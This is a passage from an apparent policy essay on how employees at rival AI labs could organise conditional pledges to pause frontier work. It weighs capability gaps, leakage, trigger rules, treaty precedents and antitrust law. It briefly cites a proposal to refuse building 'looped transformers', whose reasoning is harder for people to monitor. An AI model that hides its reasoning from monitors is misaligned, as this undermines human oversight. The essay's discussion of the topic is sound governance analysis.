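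Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, are a little further back. A commenter on the May 2026 proposal put OpenAI's best model at 160 on the index, Meta's at 155 and xAI's at 154, and assumed that the leaders gain 13.6 points a year. The commenter estimated that the "untrustworthy" labs were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. At the assumed rate, the score gaps alone amount to four to five months. The two-month figure seems to allow for the age of the models, since xAI's had been out for three months and its successor was presumably better.

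These rankings are rough. Epoch AI scored Meta's Muse Spark at 155, but its interval of 151 to 164 included the scores of every other lab's best model. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 1.5 points higher than Muse Spark, or about six weeks of progress at the commenter's rate. By August the gap looked smaller still. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that xAI's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. Labs can train their models to do well on tests, so a tie on an index may overstate the newcomer's ability.

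The gap is wider for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch puts them an average of four months behind the best closed models in 2026, or 8 points on its index. But 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months may understate the gap.

*How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis from 2026, used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. The delay was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. By this measure the gap has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) were more impressed by the newest open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they thought could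 do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Those two models are Chinese. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### Whether rivals would slow down

In July, Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. This was a small test of how rivals respond when one lab pauses, and SpaceX and Meta didn't wait. By mid-August both had released new models in the same week, and Elon Musk was predicting that the next Grok, due in three to four weeks, would "exceed all current models". But the two companies had probably finished most of the work on their models before OpenAI paused, so the releases are weak evidence of how they would respond to a six-month pause.

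Executives have reasons to keep going even when they are worried. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to hopes for AI, and that American labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China. Altman's offer to slow OpenAI down alongside its rivals, however, is some evidence that rival labs might slow down. Because the offer depended on the others joining in, it is a better argument for a pledge across several labs than for a pledge at one.

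### How much time a pause buys

Suppose all the leading labs stop capabilities work for a year, and the best lab outside the pledge is four months behind them. After four months it catches up, and by the end of the year it is eight months past the point where they stopped. Without the pause, the leaders would have been 12 months past it, so the pause has delayed the most capable model by only four months. A longer pause doesn't help, because the delay can't exceed the gap. If just one lab stops and a rival is seven weeks behind, the delay is at most seven weeks.

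Leakage happens when work or workers move to labs that the pledge does not cover, which cancels part of its effect. Here, another lab does the work that the signers stopped doing. Leakage can also happen through hiring, when people leave the covered labs and speed up the uncovered one. The table shows how much the delay depends on the uncovered lab's pace during the year.

| Pace of the uncovered lab | Delay to the most capable model |
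|---|---|
| A quarter slower than before | 7 months |
| Unchanged | 4 months |
| A tenth faster | 2.8 months |
| A quarter faster | 1 month |

If hiring made the uncovered lab a third faster, the delay would disappear. But the lab could also slow down, because labs that are behind learn from the leaders' published research and from using their products, and they would have less to copy if the leaders stopped.

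Meta is the best example of a lab that tried to return to the front rank by hiring. After its Llama 4 model flopped in 2025, it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI to recruit the founder, Alexandr Wang, and some of his best people. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) describes some offers to individual researchers worth more than $1 billion. About a year later, Axios again counted Meta among the leading labs. Meta was also adding computing power very quickly, so hiring can't explain all of its recovery.

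Signers who moved to Meta to do the same work would be breaking their promise. Colleagues who never signed are more likely to leave, since their projects have stalled and their shares may be losing value. Organisers can't hold them to a pledge, but the paused lab has a strong incentive to keep them by offering more money or other projects. Changing jobs also takes time, so a two-month pause would end before many people could move. A pledge that covers more labs reduces both kinds of leakage, because fewer labs are left to do the work or hire the workers.

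The calculation so far assumes that the covered labs stop completely. In the invented lab with 1,000 researchers, a walkout by 200 removes only a fifth of the work. If the same happened at every leading lab, the leaders would make 9.6 months of progress in a year, while the uncovered lab, starting four months behind, would end the year eight months past the leaders' starting point. The most capable model would arrive 2.4 months late. A partial walkout therefore doesn't always put the uncovered lab ahead, although it causes a shorter delay than a complete stop.

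A walkout at one lab might also frighten a government into regulating all of them, a possibility the table leaves out. The gap between labs would then hardly matter. Nobody knows how likely this is, but a researcher who is counting on it has much less need for employees at rival labs to sign.

### When the most careful lab stops first

Leakage is worse if the labs that carry on are the most reckless. Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, so they may be the easiest to recruit for a pledge. If they stopped alone, the lead would pass to people who worry less, and the pledge could make AI less safe.

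Another count is similar, though its numbers are much smaller. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute listed signatures from six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them in company leadership. It listed none from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

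The difference between six and four means nothing. Even the zeros are weak evidence, because hardly anyone signed anywhere. Fifteen signers is about one in every 1,750 employees at the first three labs, going by LinkedIn headcounts from July 2026, by which time the labs had probably grown. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 staff would be more likely than not to have no signers. Meta had 62 people on the first day's list for *Pacing the Frontier*, and its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, according to Fortune. So some people at Meta are worried enough to sign something, at least when their employer doesn't mind.

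The perverse case also depends on which lab really is the most careful, and employees are poor judges of that. The person who proposed the old 90% contract told a story about why AI engineers don't stop together. In it, engineers at Meta aren't worried about safety, so they won't quit. Engineers at DeepMind think their lab is more responsible than Meta, so they feel it would be wrong to leave the field to Meta. Engineers at OpenAI feel the same about Meta and DeepMind, and engineers at Anthropic feel the same about all three.

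The story is a guess and too neat, but it shows a problem that a pledge has to deal with. At most one of these labs can be the most responsible, so most of the engineers in the story must be wrong to think theirs is. Each of them still has a reason to refuse to stop alone. A joint pledge removes that reason for DeepMind's engineers only if it includes Meta, but then the unworried engineers at Meta can keep it from ever triggering.

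There is some evidence that labs respond differently to pressure. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave up its contracts with the US government when it refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. But employees who expect their own lab to behave well can be disappointed. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind after trying to keep the company from accepting the Pentagon's terms. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that the company later signed quietly. A researcher who refuses to pledge because she trusts her employer should ask what it has already turned down and what it lost by doing so.

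### What staff can do at one lab

A pledge at one lab is much easier to organise, because people can ask colleagues they know instead of strangers at a rival company, and organisers have to verify staff at only one employer. When the pledge triggers, the signers face managers who can grant what they ask, whereas in a pledge across five labs, managers at each can answer that they would slow down if the other four did. A single-lab pledge could also begin sooner, which matters if AI agents are taking over more of the research every month.

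One lab can also set an example. Jacob Coxon's resignation seems to have encouraged researchers elsewhere to speak out, and a walkout by 200 people would get far more attention. Staff at a second lab might find it easier to join a walkout that had already begun than to promise one in advance. But signers at the first lab would walk out with no assurance that staff at the second would follow.

A pledge needs participants from only one lab if that lab can meet its aims without a rival's consent. The June 2024 letter on protecting staff who raise concerns is an example. Its signers argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. But OpenAI could adopt every protection they asked for without falling behind Anthropic, and doing so might make hiring easier.

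When one lab limits what it builds or sells, a customer can go elsewhere. Google gave up Project Maven after its employees protested, as they had asked, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the work (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*), so the Pentagon still got its drone software.

The same thing could have happened with the classified military work that Google took on in 2026 over its employees' objections. The signers of their April letter included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that Google couldn't see how its models were being used on a network cut off from the internet. If Google had refused, the military could have turned to OpenAI, with which it already had a contract.

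### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Two months earlier, staff at Google and OpenAI had tried acting together. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its models, and Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to give in. Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to keep refusing the same demands.

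The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A conditional pledge is meant to solve the same problem of not knowing where others stand. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. According to Clubic, signers had to prove they had a company email address but could stay anonymous to the public.

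The letter grew quickly. Axios reported more than 160 signers from Google on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450 signers, almost 400 of them from Google, and said about half of all signers gave their names. Around 1 March, Mynet's *OpenAI ve Google çalışanlarından Pentagon'a karşı açık mektup* reported more than 600 people at Google and more than 90 at OpenAI. The highest dated count is 957 on 4 March (김, 2026, *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발*), although Nolan wrote of "nearly 900" six days later.

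The letter didn't stop OpenAI from making its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI said that it had kept limits on surveillance and weapons, and after criticism it wrote a ban on domestic surveillance into its policy, according to 김. The letter may have contributed to that, but OpenAI was also facing a public outcry. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

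Cross-lab organising was quick. Within about a week, roughly as many people had signed as in OpenAI's 2023 revolt, though they came from much larger companies. They also risked less than signers of a pledge would, because they were asking their employers to keep refusing something, and nobody promised to stop work if an employer gave in. People learned what their colleagues at the other company thought, but not whether those colleagues would act on it.

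Signatures mattered most at the company most likely to give in. About seven in eight of those reported around 1 March came from Google, but OpenAI was the first to make a deal. If the letter had been a pledge, a pooled threshold of 600 would have been met with almost nobody at OpenAI taking part.

### Which labs to name

Organisers could start from the length of the pause and include every lab that might overtake the paused ones before it ends. For a pause of a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might be enough. For six months, organisers would also need Meta and xAI, and the August results suggest that they may need xAI even for a much shorter pause. For a year, they would need Chinese labs as well, which trail by an average of only seven months. They would need to check the list each time signatures came up for renewal, since Meta and xAI were both well behind a year earlier.

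Only a few companies have models near the top of Epoch's index, and a university researcher who signed a pledge wouldn't slow the next such model. The person who proposed the 90% contract also thought that people overrate the big labs, because most AI researchers work elsewhere. That would be a good objection to focusing on these companies if the aim were to stop all AI research.

Each extra lab is also another place where a pledge can stall, however organisers combine the counts. If organisers can't find enough signers at xAI, they could shorten the pause enough that xAI's position no longer matters. They could also let signers return to work once a lab outside the pledge releases a model that clearly beats the paused labs' best. This would limit the damage if the pledge helped a less careful company, and it might win over researchers who fear that outcome. But managers at the paused labs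 would then know that they only had to wait for a rival to overtake them, though they would lose their lead by waiting.

The Chinese labs are the hardest to choose. The May 2026 proposal named Alibaba and DeepSeek, but in Epoch's data from that spring, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored as well as Alibaba's best model or slightly better. Both scored well above the latest DeepSeek model in the data, which was older than DeepSeek's V4. Moonshot and Z.ai could therefore overtake a paused American lab just as soon as the two named companies, but adding them would mean recruiting at four Chinese companies instead of two.

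Staff at Chinese labs could face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs, and China has few precedents for this kind of collective action. If a foreign website stored their real names and employers, a breach would endanger them, and a masked tally would offer little protection if only a handful had signed. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the superintelligence statement, so it is possible to express this worry publicly in China. But a chief executive who supports a general principle is much safer than an engineer who promises to stop work against her employer's wishes.

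Organisers who wanted to leave the Chinese labs out could keep the pause under four months, the smallest gap Epoch has measured. Some Western researchers would still refuse to sign, either because they think the real gap is smaller or because they expect the American labs to extend the pause once it starts. Asking researchers beforehand would show how many would refuse. If many would, a pledge among employees may be the wrong tool for a long pause, since only governments could make labs in China and the United States stop at the same time.

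## Requiring rival labs to be covered at the same time

After choosing which labs to name, organisers have to decide how to combine the signatures from each lab into one trigger for the pledge. For example, five labs might employ 3,500 researchers in total, of whom 750 have signed.

| Lab | Researchers | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| B | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |
| C | 800 | 130 | 16% |
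| D | 500 | 106 | 21% |
| E | 200 | 44 | 22% |

Whether anyone stops work depends on the rule.

| Rule | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold | 700 signers in total | Triggers |
| Same floor at every lab | 100 signers at each | Fails, because E has only 44 |
| Proportional floor | 20% of researchers at each | Fails, because C is 30 short |
| Any *k* of *m* labs | 20% at any three of the five | Triggers, with four labs |
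| Named labs | 20% at A, B and C, which have the best models | Fails, because C is 30 short |
| Total with a coverage test | 700 in total and 10% at each lab | Triggers |

A single lab could meet the pooled threshold by itself, as with the July letter. The May 2026 proposal uses equal floors, which are hardest on small labs.

Under the three-of-five rule, the pledge can take effect without one or two reluctant labs, but those labs then continue working. The 130 signers at Lab C may be too few to be safe from dismissal if they stop work with everyone else, but if the pledge excuses them, Lab C continues at full strength.

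If a pledge requires both a total number of signers and a minimum at each lab, strong support at Lab A can make up for weak support at Lab C. Organisers should still set the 10% minimum no lower than the share needed to protect signers at each lab, because managers at Lab C can punish their own signers however many people stop work at other labs.

### The price of strictness

If each of the five labs independently has a 60% chance of meeting its floor, the chance that all five do is 0.6^5, or 7.8%. With the seven labs in the May proposal, it would be 2.8%. For a 50% chance that all five succeed, each would need an 87% chance of meeting its floor.

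Looser rules are much more likely to be met. The probability that at least three of the five labs succeed is 0.683, which is the sum of 0.346 for exactly three, 0.259 for exactly four and 0.078 for all five. The figure for exactly three comes from the ten ways to choose the three labs, each with a probability of 0.6³ × 0.4².

Labs don't make these decisions independently. The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic drew a reaction from staff at Google and OpenAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) described workers at Amazon and Microsoft who also asked their companies to join Anthropic's refusal. The Hugging Face hack alarmed people at three labs at once.

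Suppose there is a 50% chance of a frightening incident that affects employees at every lab. If it happens, each lab is 90% likely to meet its floor, and if it doesn't, each is 30% likely. Each lab's overall chance is still 60%.

| Rule | Labs independent | One event moves every lab |
|---|---|---|
| All five labs | 8% | 30% |
| Three named labs | 22% | 38% |
| Any four of five | 34% | 47% |
| Any three of five | 68% | 58% |

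The link makes strict rules easier to meet and the loosest one harder. After an incident, the all-five rule succeeds 59% of the time and the three-of-five rule 99%. In a quiet period, the figures are 0.2% and 16%. Organisers who plan to open a pledge only after an incident can therefore use a stricter rule than the 8% figure would justify, though it would still be much less likely to succeed than the three-of-five rule.

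Success at one lab can also encourage staff at the next. Suppose the first lab has a 60% chance of meeting its floor, and each success raises the next lab's chance, to 70%, 80%, 90% and then 95%. The chance that all five succeed is then 29%. Discouragement spreads too. Under an all-five rule, staff at Lab A have little reason to sign once it is clear that Lab E has stalled. All these percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how likely staff at any real lab are to reach any floor.

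### Four agreements with participation rules

Governments have often faced this choice. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. India refused to sign because it objected to a rule that put pressure on it to join.

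By the end of 2024, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it requires were not among them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption. Even if each of the 44 had been 95% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would have been about 10%.

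The treaty has still been of some use. Its members built a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, and in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear device. Most states with nuclear weapons were willing to stop testing before the treaty obliged them to, because they gave up little by doing so. Researchers who had signed an untriggered pledge would give up far more if they stopped work anyway.

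The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It met the first condition in May 2002. But the United States, with about 36% of the emissions, had announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Without Russia's 17%, the other industrialised countries could reach only 47%. More than 120 countries had to wait for Russia, which ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February.

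The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, kept the Kyoto Protocol's thresholds of 55 countries and 55% of emissions, but counted emissions from the whole world. China produced about 20% and the United States about 18%, so the other countries could have reached 55% without either of them. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, less than 11 months after its adoption. It was also easier to join, because each country sets its own target for cutting emissions.

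A coverage test for labs could use computing power the way the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement used emissions. Organisers might require the pledge to reach its floor at three or more labs that together own at least 55% of the computing power at the leading companies. Any lab with more than 45% would then have a veto, as Russia did under Kyoto. Organisers could avoid this by lowering the percentage, but the pledge might then leave too much of the industry running.

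The National Popular Vote compact is an example of a pledge for which a pooled total is enough. Member states promise to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but only once they together hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. By the end of 2024, 17 states and Washington, DC, had joined, with 209 votes in total, and all of them had voted for Kamala Harris that year.

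The lopsided membership may limit how many more states join, but it wouldn't stop the compact from working, because 270 electoral votes decide an election whatever the other states do. A signature count alone can't do the same for an AI pledge, because if two labs supplied every signature, the other labs could still build the next model. A pledge therefore needs some test of where its signers work.

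### Minimum participation and holding out

Economists have studied why countries write such rules. Suppose the staff at each of five labs act as one group. Each group loses *c* if it stops, and gains 0.4*c* for every lab that stops, including its own.

When a lab stops, its staff lose *c*, and staff at every lab, including that one, gain 0.4*c*. If three labs stop, their staff gain 1.2*c* each and come out 0.2*c* ahead. None of the three groups wants to leave, because the other two would then lose by stopping and would go back to work. Staff at the fourth lab won't join, because they already gain 1.2*c* without stopping and would come out only 0.6*c* ahead if they joined. Without a participation rule, the pause settles at three labs.

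Now suppose the pledge takes effect only if all five join. Each group then gains 2*c* and gives up *c*, while any group that refuses gets nothing, so all five should sign. But if one lab refuses, the other four would still have a net gain of 0.6*c* each by stopping without it, so the refusing lab may doubt that they will keep working. A pledge that requires unanimity within one lab has the same weakness.

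Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that treaties without an outside enforcer tend either to have few members or to achieve little more than countries would achieve without them. The Paris Agreement fits this pattern fairly well, since nearly every country has joined but each chooses how much to do. Similarly, a pledge to refuse one dangerous kind of research might attract staff at all five labs, while a pledge to stop work for six months might attract staff at only two.

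In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice model countries that choose a treaty's minimum participation themselves, then decide whether to join, then decide how much to cut emissions. The countries chose a minimum that affected the outcome, and some but not all of them joined. Even countries that didn't intend to join could favour the rule, since they would benefit from other countries' cuts. Organisers who survey researchers about the best rule should expect the same thing, since someone at Lab D may want a strict floor at Labs A, B and C without planning to sign.

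When a rule makes one party indispensable, that party can ask for something in return. In 2001, after the United States had left, negotiators nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim under Kyoto for carbon absorbed by its forests, from about 18 to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said this would help the protocol. Russia held out even though it had little to lose by ratifying, since its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy and it could expect to sell its spare allowances.

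Staff at a lab that is 30 signatures short could also hold out for concessions, such as a shorter pause, an exemption for their best project or a larger share of the fund that pays strikers. The last individual signer needed is less likely to bargain, because she would have to reveal that she hadn't signed and many others could take her place. The danger comes from organisers or well-known researchers who can get a whole lab to sign.

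Managers can also exploit the rule. If every lab must meet its floor for the pledge to take effect, a chief executive who opposes the pause can block the pledge at all the other labs by keeping his own below its floor. He could do that by giving 30 people pay rises.

Organisers can reduce these risks by fixing the terms before anyone signs and by making no single lab essential, as the Paris rule did. If the pledge requires any four of five labs, Lab E can't demand much when Lab C might join instead. But making every lab replaceable only makes sense if the pledge would still work without any one of them. If organisers named Lab C because it could overtake the others within weeks, letting the pledge take effect without it would defeat the purpose.

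### When one lab falls below its floor

Signers at one lab may start returning to work after a month or accept an offer from their managers, so the pledge has to specify what happens to the other signers.

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership drops below the number it needed to take effect, unless its text says so. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, and the agreement remains in force. Countries that stay in the agreement can adjust their own targets, but researchers who are still on strike after a rival lab's employees return to work may see that lab take the lead.

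A rule that lets everyone return to work as soon as one lab falls below its floor is fragile. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 5% chance of falling below its floor in any month. The chance that none does so within six months is only 21%. If the pledge instead continues while at least three labs stay above their floors, the chance that it lasts six months is 88%. Letting one lab end the pledge for everyone also gives every employer a reason to break its own strike first, because doing so would send its rivals' researchers back to work too, and the employer could claim that it had no choice.

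Setting a lower threshold for continuing the pledge than for starting it would help. Organisers could require 20% of researchers at each lab to trigger the pledge and 10% to keep it going, and give any lab that fell below 10% two weeks to recover. If it didn't, signers at other labs could choose whether to carry on. The National Popular Vote compact has a stronger safeguard, because a state that withdraws in the last six months of a president's term remains bound until the next one takes office. Organisers can't compel researchers to stay on strike, so they can only make leaving slower or more embarrassing.

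### Stopping together or in turn

If all the labs stop on the same morning, none has to trust that the others will follow. Everyone also gets the same publicity and can see at once who has kept the promise. But a common date affects labs unequally, since one may be halfway through a training run while another has just released a model and has little urgent work.

Staff could instead stop in turn, with Lab B following a week after Lab A if enough people at Lab A have really stopped. Lab B's signers would then be responding to something they had seen. But Lab A's staff would bear nearly all the risk, since Lab B's signers may lose their nerve, and Lab B's managers would have a week to find the signers and make them offers.

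It seems better for staff at rival labs to stop work on the same day than to take turns. Short alternating stoppages, such as two days at Lab A and then three at Lab B, might build trust with less sacrifice, but US labour law doesn't protect planned on-and-off strikes. A private check a day or two before a joint walkout could confirm that signers still intend to act, though it would also alert any manager with an informant among them.

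### Reciprocal refusals

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposed a smaller version of joint coverage, in which organised staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could both refuse to build the same risky model. His example was a "looped transformer", a design whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor.

Alexander conceded that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design, but he thought a deal between two groups could give the industry a standard to rally around or give governments a starting point. In an extreme case, he thought, the groups might force the beginnings of a pause on both companies.

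Like other narrow pledges, this one should be easier to fill than a pledge for a full stop. If each lab's group has an independent 60% chance of getting enough support, two labs will both succeed 36% of the time, while five labs will all succeed 8% of the time.

Each group can also watch its own employer. Staff at Anthropic would probably know if their colleagues were building a looped transformer, while OpenAI's managers would have to guess. But the two groups can't freely share what they know, because a lab's unreleased designs are trade secrets. The alleged leak over which three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in October was about looped transformers, according to Alexander. The groups would be safer agreeing on a list of forbidden designs from published research, without telling each other whether their employers were working on any of them.

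The groups at the rival labs would also need to agree on who commits first, because the promise "We will refuse if you refuse" is kept whether both groups refuse or neither does. A lawyer could hold both promises and release them together once each group had reached its minimum number of signers.

### Whether antitrust law allows it

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Alexander claimed that negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies, so workers could make deals to slow research even when their executives could not.

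US antitrust law largely exempts strikes in ordinary labour disputes. The exemption rests on the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that human labour is not a commodity, and on later laws and rulings. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a union is exempt while it acts in its own interest and does not combine with groups outside the labour movement. A year earlier, in *Apex Hosiery v. Leader*, it had ruled that a violent sit-down strike did not break antitrust law even though it stopped a factory from shipping stockings. The strikers wanted a union contract, and the lost output was a side effect.

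A pledge to slow AI is harder to defend than the stocking strike because reducing output is its purpose. The signers could answer that they are selling their labour, not competing to sell AI, and that neither they nor their employers would profit from the slowdown. No court appears to have decided a case like this.

The exemption is weakest when employers join the agreement. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), New York's electrical workers had joined with manufacturers and contractors to shut out equipment made elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the union had lost its protection by helping businesses do what they could not legally do themselves. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it held that a union also loses the exemption when it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on their competitors.

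This complicates Alexander's suggestion that employee groups could help executives whose "hands are tied". The more Altman and Amodei want the deal, the more it looks like an agreement between their companies with staff as the go-between. Alexander acknowledged in a footnote that his example may "straddle the border of legality", depending partly on whether it seemed like a deal between the two executives and whether the demand was purely political. He was still keen on such cases because he thought a lawsuit might outlast the time left before AGI (AI that matches people at most work), the publicity would help and the penalties would probably be weak, though employees with mortgages may worry more about the penalties than he did.

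Labour law adds another limit. In 1980, an American dockworkers' union refused to unload Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the refusal was an illegal secondary boycott, meaning pressure on one business to make it stop dealing with another, despite its political motive. Reciprocal refusals are probably not secondary boycotts, because each group strikes against its own employer over that employer's product. A strike at OpenAI to make it stop trading with a company that supplies Anthropic would be a secondary boycott.

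Consultants have a weaker claim than employees to the labor exemption from antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were independent contractors, and the Court treated their refusal as price fixing. An appeals court did protect Puerto Rican jockeys in 2022 without asking whether they were employees, but their dispute was about pay for their work.

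Four subscribers to AI services have already tried to use an employee letter as evidence. On 18 September 2026, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the July statement signed by senior employees of several labs. They argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

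The suit names companies, not employees, and much of the July letter asked for government action, which the antitrust laws generally leave people free to seek. No court has yet accepted the theory. As of 16 November, the judge had only refused SpaceXAI's request to be separated from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). But a pledge that required signatures from four rival labs would be a far more explicit agreement than the letter, and lawyers for customers or investors would surely read it. Executives should not take part in the pledge, and the companies should not fund it.

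### Pauses agreed by companies

Companies face the same problem more directly. The law firm Holland & Knight warned in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, and that existing safe harbours protect it only partly. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

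Federal officials have responded coolly to proposals for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered the labs a meeting. The department can also review a specific plan in advance. Customers could still sue after a meeting or a favourable review, but an exemption written into a statute could prevent that.

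The most detailed plan for a joint pause is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It proposes that when any developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer should stop work on it and the others should stop work on similar models. Each would resume only after meeting a safety standard. Evidence of danger triggers the pause, regardless of how many people are worried.

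They compared four ways to run the scheme:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They sign a contract with penalties for breaking it.
- They all hire the same auditor, who tests their models and tells them when to stop and resume.
- The law requires them to pause.

Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was especially promising because it was more reliable than goodwill and easier to achieve than a law. They also guessed that separate agreements with a third party would avoid antitrust trouble, but said they weren't experts. That may be too hopeful, because American courts have sometimes found a conspiracy when rivals each made a deal with the same middleman, knowing that the others were too. An auditor who checks for dangerous capabilities would have a better defence than a middleman who fixes prices, though.

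Amodei's September essay proposed a similar sequence, starting with outside evaluators inside each lab and moving to common limits agreed between companies and then between governments. He asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that a few powerful labs in one country would set the rules for everyone. His objection is weaker against an employee pledge, since researchers who stop work can't prevent Cohere from continuing.

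A company agreement would do more than a pledge if it held. A pledge removes only its signers, while a company agreement could also halt the computers and AI agents, and would cover everyone at the lab, including those who never wanted to pause. But a handful of executives can abandon a company agreement in an afternoon, and outsiders might not find out for months.

Employees could therefore promise to stop work only if their own company broke a public commitment to pause. Each lab would need just its own floor, because the companies' agreement would already cover the rivals. But if a court found that agreement illegal, employees who had organised to enforce it might have trouble claiming that they were only taking part in a labour dispute.

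## Letting signers name their own numbers

Under every rule so far, organisers choose the numbers, and each researcher can only accept them or stay out. But a researcher with savings may be willing to stop work alongside 50 colleagues, while another, whose visa depends on her job, may want 300. Organisers could instead ask each signer how many others must stop before she will, then work out from the answers who should act.

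### The crowd that stops at one

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One of them will riot even if nobody else does. Another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to someone who needs to see 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, then the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

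If someone who needs two other rioters replaces the person who needed one, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but reporters would describe one as a mob and the other as respectable people watching a troublemaker.

Granovetter thought the same model could describe strikes. He expected untenured teachers to wait for more colleagues to join than tenured teachers would, because an employer can easily punish a small group of strikers.

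Chance could also decide the outcome. If each crowd were a random 100 people from a city with the same even spread of numbers, about 37% of crowds would contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% would have one such person and nobody willing to join after one. So just over half of the crowds would produce one rioter or none.

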